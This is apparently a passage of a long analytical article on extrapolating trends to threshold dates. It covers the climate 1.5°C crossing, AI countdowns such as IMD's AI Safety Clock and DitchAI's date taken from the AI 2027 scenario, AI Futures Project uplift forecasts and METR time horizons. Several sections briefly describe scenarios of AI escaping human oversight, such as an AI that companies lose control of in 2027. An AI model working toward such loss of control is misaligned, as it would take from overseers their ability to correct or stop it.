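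A long series does reduce the effect of noise. Suppose the last year in a 30-year window is 0.2°C hotter than the trend, perhaps because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. That year raises the least-squares slope by about 0.013°C per decade. In a ten-year window, it would raise the slope by 0.11°C per decade, more than eight times as much. Even with the 30-year window, if the trend line is 0.1°C below the threshold and rising at 0.25°C per decade, one such year brings the crossing forward by about 14 months.

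But a longer window takes longer to reflect a change in the trend. The slope of a 30-year line is an average centred 15 years in the past, so if warming has sped up since then, the line underestimates the current rate and the projected date keeps getting earlier as new data come in. Using 50 years would reduce the noise but lengthen the delay. More accurate thermometers wouldn't help, because the error comes from fitting a straight line to warming that may be accelerating.

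The crossing date also depends on how the threshold is defined. Temperature measurements from 1850 to 1900, the baseline period, are sparse, and an error of 0.1°C in the baseline would move the crossing date by about four years at today's rate of warming. By Copernicus's figures, 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than that period, but the limit wasn't considered broken because it refers to long-term warming. The IPCC dates a crossing to the midpoint of a 20-year average, so observations alone couldn't confirm a crossing in 2030 until about 2040.

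## AI countdowns built on judged scores, 2023 to 2026

Climate researchers extrapolate from thermometer and satellite readings, but no instrument measures how close AI is to matching people or escaping their control. Several people and organisations have therefore used their own judgement to score the distance. Five such measures ran at some point between 2023 and 2026, and only two of them come with a date.

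### One man's percentage

In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2026), Alan Thompson, an AI consultant to companies and governments, keeps a running percentage of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost anything a person can. He logs announcements from AI and robotics companies and decides after each one whether to raise the number. He publishes no date for 100%, but some readers have estimated one by fitting curves to his percentages. In June 2023, one reader fitted an exponential curve and got July 2025. Another fitted a polynomial and got a later date.

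Thompson's countdown stood at 94% in July 2025, so it was six points short of 100% when the exponential date passed. It rose to 95% that September, 96% in November, 97% in January 2026 and 98% in July 2026. The second reader was right to expect a slower finish, but the countdown had still not reached 100% a year after the first date.

An exponential curve needs a bigger gain every year, but a percentage can't exceed 100, and the hardest tasks usually come last. Thompson's definition of AGI requires a body, and his tests include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture. He raised his score to 98% because of robot models that could unscrew a light bulb in 92% of attempts. The same models could install one in only 36%, so he left the furniture test open.

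A straight line through the two July readings reaches 100% in January 2027. But the gap to 100% shrank by two thirds between those readings, from six points to two. If it keeps shrinking by two thirds each year, it will never close, although a display rounded to whole numbers would show 100% from about October 2027.

Thompson alone decides what a percentage point is worth. Between January and June 2026 he logged six robotics announcements without moving the countdown from 97%, then raised it to 98% after a seventh. His threshold is also loose, because he defines AGI in two ways. One is a machine that performs at the level of an average human. The other, a far higher standard, is a machine that understands the world at least as well as any human in practically every field. Other people use lower thresholds. Thompson's log records that in March 2026, when the countdown stood at 97%, Jensen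 Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term AGI, declared that AGI had already arrived.

### IMD's minutes

The Swiss business school IMD launched its AI Safety Clock, inspired by the Doomsday Clock, in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2024). Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled" AGI, acting without human oversight, could do significant harm to humanity. IMD scores AI on sophistication (how well it reasons), autonomy (how independently it acts) and execution (how much it can do in the physical world). It also follows regulation, which could in principle move the hands back.

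IMD's *AI Safety Clock* describes a method based on software that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, supplemented by desk research and expert opinion. It gives no weights for the three dimensions and no rule for converting these inputs into minutes.

| Setting | Minutes to midnight | Minutes lost per month since the previous setting |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | – |
| December 2024 | 26 | 1.0 |
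| February 2025 | 24 | 1.0 |
| September 2025 | 20 | 0.57 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 0.33 |

The clock's four-minute move in September 2025 came seven months after the previous setting, a slower pace than in the first five months. IMD (2025) called it the clock's biggest leap yet and took the first year's moves as a sign that risk was escalating faster. The pace slowed again before March 2026, and IMD still gives the reading as 18 minutes.

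IMD doesn't extend these settings to a date, but readers can. The hands moved 11 minutes in the 18 months from the first setting to the last. At that rate, the remaining 18 minutes would take about 29 months, putting midnight around September 2028. A line through the September 2024, December 2024 and February 2025 settings, which fits all three exactly, gives February 2027. A line through the last two settings gives September 2030. If the remaining minutes instead keep falling by about 27% a year, the clock would reach one minute to midnight in the spring of 2035 but would never reach midnight.

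The school rejects this use of its clock. It describes the settings as a signal of trends and compares predicting uncontrolled AGI to betting on a lottery without being sure that a ticket exists. IMD (2026) expects the next move to depend less on the release of another powerful model than on developments such as fully autonomous agents that run continuously across organisations with little oversight. If so, the months since the last move are a poor guide to the next one. It would also be hard to prove the clock wrong about midnight, because midnight is when AI *could* do serious harm and doesn't require any particular event.

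### A scale from 0 to 1

The Singularity Index has a more explicit design. Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, describes it as one number from 0 to 1, where 1 is the threshold of superintelligence and the score is the share of the distance that AI has already covered. Experts each fill in a questionnaire on their own, without discussion, so that they don't copy one another. They score five domains:

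- reasoning, which has the largest weight
- the trajectory of capabilities
- autonomy
- AI's ability to improve itself
- infrastructure and computing power

Governance and international competition appear beside the score but don't affect it. Caruso publishes the median and spread of the answers, never an individual's score, and promises not to publish a reading until at least ten qualified experts have responded. He updates the number only when a round of questionnaires is complete, so news between rounds doesn't change it.

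In July 2026 Caruso was still recruiting for the first full round, and the only public reading was a preliminary baseline from a small pool. One reading is too few to fit a curve, and Caruso says the index does not predict a date.

Caruso also acknowledges that the threshold has no crisp definition and that experts tend to be overconfident and share the same assumptions. He considers the choice of experts the biggest unsolved problem. With only ten experts, that choice can decide the result. If five answer 0.3 and five answer 0.7, the median is 0.5, which none of them believes. Replacing one low scorer with another high scorer raises the median to 0.7, even though nothing about AI has changed. Caruso intends to publish the spread of scores, which would at least show the disagreement.

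One of the five domains, the trajectory of capabilities, describes how fast AI is improving, while the index as a whole is meant to show how far AI has come. This mismatch would cause problems for anyone who later tried to extrapolate the index. If progress slowed, the trajectory score could fall and pull the index down even though no AI system had become less capable. A curve fitted to the index would also count the speed of progress twice, once in the readings and once in the slope.

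The publisher, Q16, has no AI model to sell and no funding that depends on a date, but it sells a paid tier with the underlying analysis. Caruso discloses this and argues that it gives Q16 a reason to be accurate. It may also give Q16 a reason to publish a number that subscribers want to keep checking, though this conflict of interest is milder than an AI company's.

### A date between two points in a story

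DitchAI's campaign page *The clock is running* counts down to 9 October 2027, which it presents as the point of no return for human oversight of AI. The date comes from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and, in one ending, lose control of the resulting AI.

The calculation uses a "hacking horizon", a measure of how long a hacking task an AI system can handle, expressed in hours of human work. DitchAI takes three figures from the scenario's security forecast. The leading American project reaches 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours in December, and loss of control requires about 3,000 hours. The campaign then interpolates, which means it estimates a value between two given points. If the horizon grows exponentially from $A$ to $B$, it reaches the threshold $T$ after a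 fraction $f$ of the interval, where

$$f = \frac{\ln(T/A)}{\ln(B/A)} = \frac{\ln(3{,}000/400)}{\ln(200{,}000/400)} = \frac{2.015}{6.215} = 0.324.$$

Of the 122 days from 31 August to 31 December, 32.4% is 39.6 days, which puts the crossing on 9 October, the campaign's date. But the figures are dated only by month. Counting from 1 August to 1 December, also 122 days, moves the crossing to about 9 September. A straight line between the end-of-month dates would cross the threshold on 1 September, because 3,000 is barely above 400 on a scale that runs to 200,000.

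Doubling the threshold to 6,000 hours would delay the date by only two weeks, because the horizon doubles every two weeks in this part of the scenario.

Interpolation is normally safer than extrapolation because the curve has to pass through a known value on each side. Here both values are guesses about the future, taken from the same scenario.

DitchAI gives a wide range, from February 2027 to late 2030, on the grounds that events in the scenario's 2027 could unfold five times faster or slower. These dates follow only if the change of speed begins on 1 January 2027. The countdown ends 281 days later. Dividing that by five gives 56 days, or 26 February 2027, and multiplying it by five gives 1,405 days, or early November 2030. The range therefore assumes that everything before 2027 happens on schedule.

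In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. DitchAI also calls its date a "median estimate", but a scenario's date isn't a median unless its makers say it is. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

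The campaign also makes the threshold sound more final than the forecast does. It tells readers that after this point "there's no going back". Under the forecast's definition, which the campaign quotes, humans could still regain control, but only by physically shutting everything down.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project derives its dates differently from the other four makers and documents its assumptions more fully. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

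The group previously based its forecasts on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or how much the growth of time horizons will speed up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the group's forecast because changing the one parameter for this speed-up could move its date from 2028 to 2049. It suggested that even rough estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI help multiplies the speed of some work, could narrow the range. In August 2026 the group made coding uplift the basis of its preferred forecasting method.

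Data on coding uplift are thin and mostly come from asking people. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic put uplift at 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and at 4 with one released in April 2026. The surveys also differ in method. The AI Futures Project notes that the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. A METR study found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo weighed these figures and a colleague's private estimate, and settled on a present uplift of 2.

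He then needed a growth rate. The group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. On that scale the surveys show a rise from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, in seven months, which means a doubling time of about two months. The newer model was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If $U$ is present uplift, $T$ is the uplift that marks the Automated Coder and $D$ is the doubling time, the wait is

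$$t = D \log_2\frac{T-1}{U-1}.$$

Kokotajlo set $T$ at 20. His numbers give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which runs from mid-August 2026 to May 2028. The table changes one of his numbers at a time. The dates other than May 2028 come from this formula and are not the group's forecasts.

| Change to Kokotajlo's numbers | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 4, as in the later survey | September 2027 |
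| Present uplift 1.2, the top of METR's range | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 1.04, the bottom of METR's range | April 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold 32, as in the group's full model | September 2028 |

The choice of threshold again affects the date least. Changing the estimate of present uplift moves the date by more than two and a half years, which is unusual for something researchers could in principle measure now.

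Kokotajlo argues that staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the bias were growing. That is true if they exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate uplift itself by a constant factor, which would make growth look slower than it is. If both survey figures are 20% too high, for example, the true values are 1.04 and 3.33, uplift minus 1 has grown 56-fold, and the doubling time is 1.2 months instead of two.

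Research output also depends on work other than coding, so METR (2026) converts the increase in code into an increase in research using the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula from economics. If AI multiplies code output by $M$ and leaves other work unchanged, researcher uplift is $M^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, researchers work about 2.8 times as fast. If they spend only 30% of their time on coding, they work about 1.9 times as fast. METR describes the assumption that AI doesn't help with other work as pessimistic.

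### Why they subtract 1

An uplift of 1 means AI has no effect, so AI's contribution is uplift minus 1, which has a true zero. An exponential fitted to uplift itself treats the baseline of 1, which people would have achieved without AI, as if it were growing too.

Suppose uplift rises from 1.2 to 2.0 in a year. Uplift has grown by only 67%, but AI's contribution, the amount above 1, has grown fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.0. The table projects both growth rates forward.

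| Months after uplift reaches 2.0 | Exponential in uplift minus 1 | Exponential in uplift |
|---|---|---|
| –24 | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| –12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 22 | 20 | 5.1 |
| 54 | 1,400 | 20 |

Both curves go through the same two observations, but the curve for uplift minus 1 reaches 20 after about 22 months and the curve for raw uplift after about 54. Extending them backwards helps to choose between them. The raw uplift curve implies that AI slowed engineers down by 28% two years before the second observation, and by more before that. The curve for uplift minus 1 approaches no effect, as it should for a tool that people were only beginning to use.

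Subtracting this baseline makes sense because, unlike the zero of the invented risk index, it has a meaning. But that doesn't show that the remainder grows exponentially. The 1,400 in the last row illustrates the risk of assuming it does, since no one expects software engineers to work 1,400 times as fast just because two surveys lie on such a curve.

Subtracting the baseline also makes the projected date more sensitive to errors in early readings. In the example, uplift would reach 20 in 15 months instead of 22 if the first reading had been 1.1 instead of 1.2, and in 29 months if it had been 1.3. A developer would struggle to notice the difference between working 10% and 30% faster, yet it nearly doubles the wait. Without the subtraction, the same change lengthens the wait by less than 40%, from 46 months to 64.

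The group's full model lets the doubling time vary. It assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows a logistic curve, and that AI-driven research then speeds up AI progress. As a result, uplift minus 1 grows roughly exponentially for some time, then faster as the Automated Coder approaches.

### Three authors and several revisions

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each run the model with their own numbers. They combine the uplift forecast with others based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, then adjust the result for what they think the model leaves out. In August 2026 they had three quite different forecasts for the Automated Coder, all conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

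| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' earliest plausible dates are within five months of each other, but their medians are more than two years apart and their latest dates are forty years apart. Lifland put his date later partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

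Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and revenue gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But the three estimates aren't independent, because he chose the inputs for all of them. He said that he "just made guesses about the parameters" before the group calculated the results. The group acknowledges that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

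The forecast dates have moved by years in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind AI 2027 and put full automation of coding three to five years later. The Independent reported this as the delay of a "doom timeline". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements from METR. Kokotajlo had also lowered his threshold from a time horizon of three years to one year, at an 80% success rate, because one new model had impressed him. On a simple exponential with the four-month doubling time he was using, lowering the threshold this much brings the date forward by about six months. By August his median was November 2027, two years earlier than in December.

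The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by that month. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ its best human researchers without AI.

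Lifland and colleagues' own extrapolation of self-reported uplift gave a later date, mid-2028. This was the latest date from any of the simple methods they tried, most of which gave the second half of 2027. They suspected that assuming exponential growth made the date too late and that overstated self-reports made it too early. The new forecast therefore rests mainly on METR's estimate of the overall pace, not on the August uplift curve.

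Lifland's median date for such a researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027 in one step. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but thought it was too large. He put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argued that people should have acted on the companies' own reports months earlier. He attributes part of the forecast's sensitivity to exponential growth, where a small change in acceleration can move an event by years.

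### Why publish such numbers at all

The makers of these countdowns have a serious case for having an outsider collect the scores. The AI companies have the best information, but their leaders also raise money on the strength of their forecasts. Caruso's main example is Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away and by mid-2026 said it was about two. Son said he had deliberately given a long estimate the first time. An outsider who collects experts' separate scores on a fixed schedule removes that incentive, although Caruso admits that independence doesn't make the experts right.

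IMD argues that combining judgements from people with different expertise is less risky than trusting any one of them, and that a clock reaches policymakers and business leaders who would never read a technical forecast. DitchAI wants public pressure, which it credits with changing nuclear policy, environmental law and the oversight of bioethics. Both arguments support making the danger easy to grasp, but they offer much less support for a countdown to a particular day, because readers who remember only the date, 9 October 2027, may dismiss the whole subject once that day has passed.

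The strongest argument comes from how the AI Futures Project works. Kokotajlo recommends writing down a detailed path for the future, waiting, comparing it with events and then adjusting the forecast. The group did this with AI 2027 and published the result when events were running behind the scenario. It also disclosed that its model had given a probability of less than 4% to what METR later reported. Readers can change the inputs on its website and see how the date changes, so they can argue about the doubling time of uplift instead of whether the forecasters are optimists or pessimists.

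IMD's readers can't do the same, because IMD doesn't say how much more autonomy would move its clock one minute closer to midnight. Thompson's dated log at least shows which announcements moved his percentage. But none of its readings gives the chance of a defined event by a defined date, so later events can't contradict them as they could the 4%.

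## AI time horizons and the choice of endpoints, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project took one of its inputs, the time horizon, from METR, which gives AI systems tasks that it has also given to people. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR bases the series on thousands of recorded attempts and publishes its data and code, so outsiders can rerun the analysis. But the dates people derive from it differ by more than a year, depending on which models they treat as the start and the end.

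### From task times to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a trading program run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and based those tasks' lengths on the times of the people who succeeded. It then ran 13 AI models released from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks.

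The next step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results, because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. As METR writes it, a model with horizon $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at a chosen success rate gives

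$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

so the horizon at 80% success is $h$ times $(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, a shallow curve on which the model has a 71% chance at a one-hour task and still a 30% chance at a twenty-hour one.

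METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. A horizon of almost five hours therefore doesn't mean that people can give the model five hours of work and expect the model to finish it. It also doesn't mean that the model works alone for five hours, since AI systems are usually much faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

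METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line through the logarithms. In March 2025, the fit showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. The best model had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the threshold was a working month, or 167 hours. Reaching it would take 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years. Kwa and colleagues gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031 and called the extrapolation naive. They also wrote that AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the results carried over to real work. If all the measured horizons were ten times too long, the crossing would come only 3.3 doublings later, a delay of less than two years.

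### One set of models, three growth rates

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and published doubling times for three periods. The table uses each doubling time to project growth from 4.8 hours to 167 hours, starting at the release of Opus 4.5. That growth takes $\log_2(167/4.8)$, or about 5.1 doublings.

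| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Wait at the new rate | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1,000 days | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 670 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 450 days | February 2027 |

The threshold and the current level are the same in every row, so the choice of starting year alone moves the date by eighteen months. If growth sped up in 2023 or 2024, the fit since 2019 includes a slower period that has ended, much as Copernicus's 30-year line lags behind faster warming. If growth didn't speed up, the shorter windows mostly add noise. When models are evenly spaced in time, halving the window also halves the number of points, and together these make the error in the slope about 2.8 times as large. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since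 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and the crossing dates at the two ends are nine months apart.

The new tasks made growth since 2023 look faster because they lowered the time-horizon estimates at the start of the trend line and raised those at the end. Estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, both from 2025, rose by 55% and 11%. A line through only the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 172 days with the old estimates and 151 days with the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new series measures a slightly different thing.

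The rate since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, instead of rerunning them. The agreement between the two fits is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

People who repeat a doubling time often leave out the period it was measured over. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026) gave the doubling time on the original plot as four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is roughly the later rate for models since 2023.

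### Why the first and last points pull hardest

If $x_i$ are the dates, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $y_i$ are the logarithms of the readings, the least-squares slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})\,y_i}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Suppose one reading, $y_k$, turns out to be higher by $\delta$ and the others stay the same. The slope then changes by

$$\Delta b = \delta\,\frac{x_k-\bar{x}}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

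A reading's effect on the growth rate is proportional to its distance in time from the average date, so the middle reading of the invented index, which fell on that date, had no influence. Raising the last reading increases the growth rate, while raising the first lowers it. For $n$ evenly spaced readings, the fraction for the last one is $6/(n(n+1))$, which is 0.20 for five readings and 0.05 for ten.

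The table shows what this does to the invented index of 20, 25, 32, 40 and 50, which crossed 100 in year 7.0.

| Reading changed | Crossing if it is 10% lower | Crossing if it is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| First (20) | Year 6.7 | Year 7.3 |
| Middle (32) | Year 7.1 | Year 6.9 |
| Last (50) | Year 7.6 | Year 6.5 |

The first and last readings affect the slope equally, but the last moves the crossing date further. Lowering the last reading from 50 to 45 makes the line flatter and lower, and both changes delay the crossing. Lowering the first reading makes the line lower but steeper, so these effects partly cancel.

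Most of the models METR measured date from 2023 or later, so GPT-2, from February 2019, is far from the average date. Thomas Kwa, first author of the March 2025 paper, argued in a January 2026 note for METR that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, because the slope is pretty similar. That is roughly true. On a line from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubles every 198 days if GPT-2 starts at three seconds and every 164 days if it starts at half a second. A sixfold error in GPT-2's horizon changes the rate by about a fifth, because the line spans more than twelve doublings.

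A trend fitted from 2023 covers only six or seven doublings, so the measurements at each end have to be more accurate, and the latest model is usually the hardest to measure. Opus 4.5's original 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of 3.5 doublings. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether its true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. At 131 days per doubling, even that narrower range corresponds to almost four months of growth on the trend.

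### METR's doubts about its own series

METR has acknowledged weaknesses in the series, several of which affect the newest models most. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and its staff estimated the rest. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry found that 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual timed attempts within a factor of three. Errors that large probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be ranked among the longest. Barry's rough correction lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but he couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

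No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, so the 167-hour threshold is well beyond anything METR has tested. It is also unclear what a month-long task would be. Kwa points out that most work of that length involves collaboration, while METR's tasks are all self-contained. If an AI system had a three-year horizon, we couldn't tell from METR's method whether it could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's regular feedback.

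In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old procedure penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves were too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the available tasks, and a shallower curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made the model's horizon too long. The same mistake tended to make weak models' horizons too short, so the trend line was too steep. The correction lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

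The curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. Barry changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which moves its halfway point toward longer tasks, and removing those failures moves it back. Other reasonable curves that Barry tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

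A handful of tasks can affect the estimate even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out barely affected most models but cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few research engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100% and Opus 4.5 had scored between 0% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop reflects the noise in a small task set. Leaving those tasks out still delays the crossing date by three months. If the horizon doubles every 131 days from February 2026, it reaches one month in June 2027 when it starts at 12 hours, and in September when it starts at 7 hours 11 minutes.

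Barry concludes that reasonable choices mostly leave the horizons inside METR's published intervals, and that the selection of tasks is the largest source of error. But horizons can vary a lot and still fall inside those intervals. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours.

By May 2026 the models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had no measurements for some other new models, including GPT-5.5, because its capacity is limited, so its choice of which models to test also affects where the line ends.

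In November 2026, METR summed up its view in the title of a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

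Witkin, an outside critic, argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. The choice of people matters, because Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on METR's own software problems as the staff who maintained the code. If the maintainers' times were the standard and that ratio held for every task, the crossing would come 10 to 18 months later at 131 days per doubling. The choice of work matters more, since Kwa and colleagues report horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. At the same doubling time, horizons on those tasks would lag by about two years or more.

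### Whether the faster growth is real

Kwa responds that METR set out to estimate the long-run slope, and that none of these problems changes it much. Counting a different group of people or kind of work multiplies all the horizons by a similar factor, which barely changes the slope. Random errors in the task times matter little because task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000.

Several checks support the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues found that, with the shortest tasks excluded, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. Horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate, and performance on the messier tasks, which are more like real work, showed a similar trend. Horizons on a separate set of programming problems also grew exponentially, with an even shorter doubling time. When METR moved to new testing software, Opus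 4.5's horizon on the old tasks fell only from 289 minutes to 270.

This defence is weaker for the recent rate. Kwa relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging the 2025 acceleration if it has consistently overestimated or underestimated the length of its long tasks. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half the new estimate and GPT-4's estimate were right, the horizon would have doubled every 179 days between the two models instead of every 151. Over the much longer rise from GPT-2, the same error would matter about half as much.

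Even so, noise in METR's tasks probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had suggested that growth might have been faster since 2024, though they had only six data points. Over the next nine months, horizons grew about sixfold, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have given a factor of 2.4. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well several curves, fitted to four measures of AI progress, predicted data that hadn't been used to fit them. Three of the four measures, including METR's, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

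The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar with its own hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the revised trend. AISI couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it says its fitted curve is not a prediction.

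*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* accepts the higher growth rate but expects it to be temporary. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. AI companies have been increasing the share of computing power they devote to it, and once that share is large it can't keep growing as fast. If this is right, the 131-day line fits the recent past well but is a poor basis for forecasting 2028.

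A combined series can also speed up without any of its parts doing so. Todd gives the example of AI companies' revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of the total rose as Anthropic's share grew. Todd thought in spring 2026 that it was too early to say whether AI progress as a whole was accelerating. The later evidence makes a doubling time below seven months much more likely than not, but it doesn't settle whether to use 131 days, 89 days or some other figure.

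### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's own index, AECI, combines its models' scores on many tests. When Anthropic looked for a change of pace in spring 2026, the measured speed-up depended heavily on where it put the break. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, moving the break by one model changed the speed-up from 1.86 times to 4.28 times. The same post converted Mythos Preview's jump on the index into METR's units and got a horizon of 87 hours, which METR's tasks were far too short to check.

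For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. They estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

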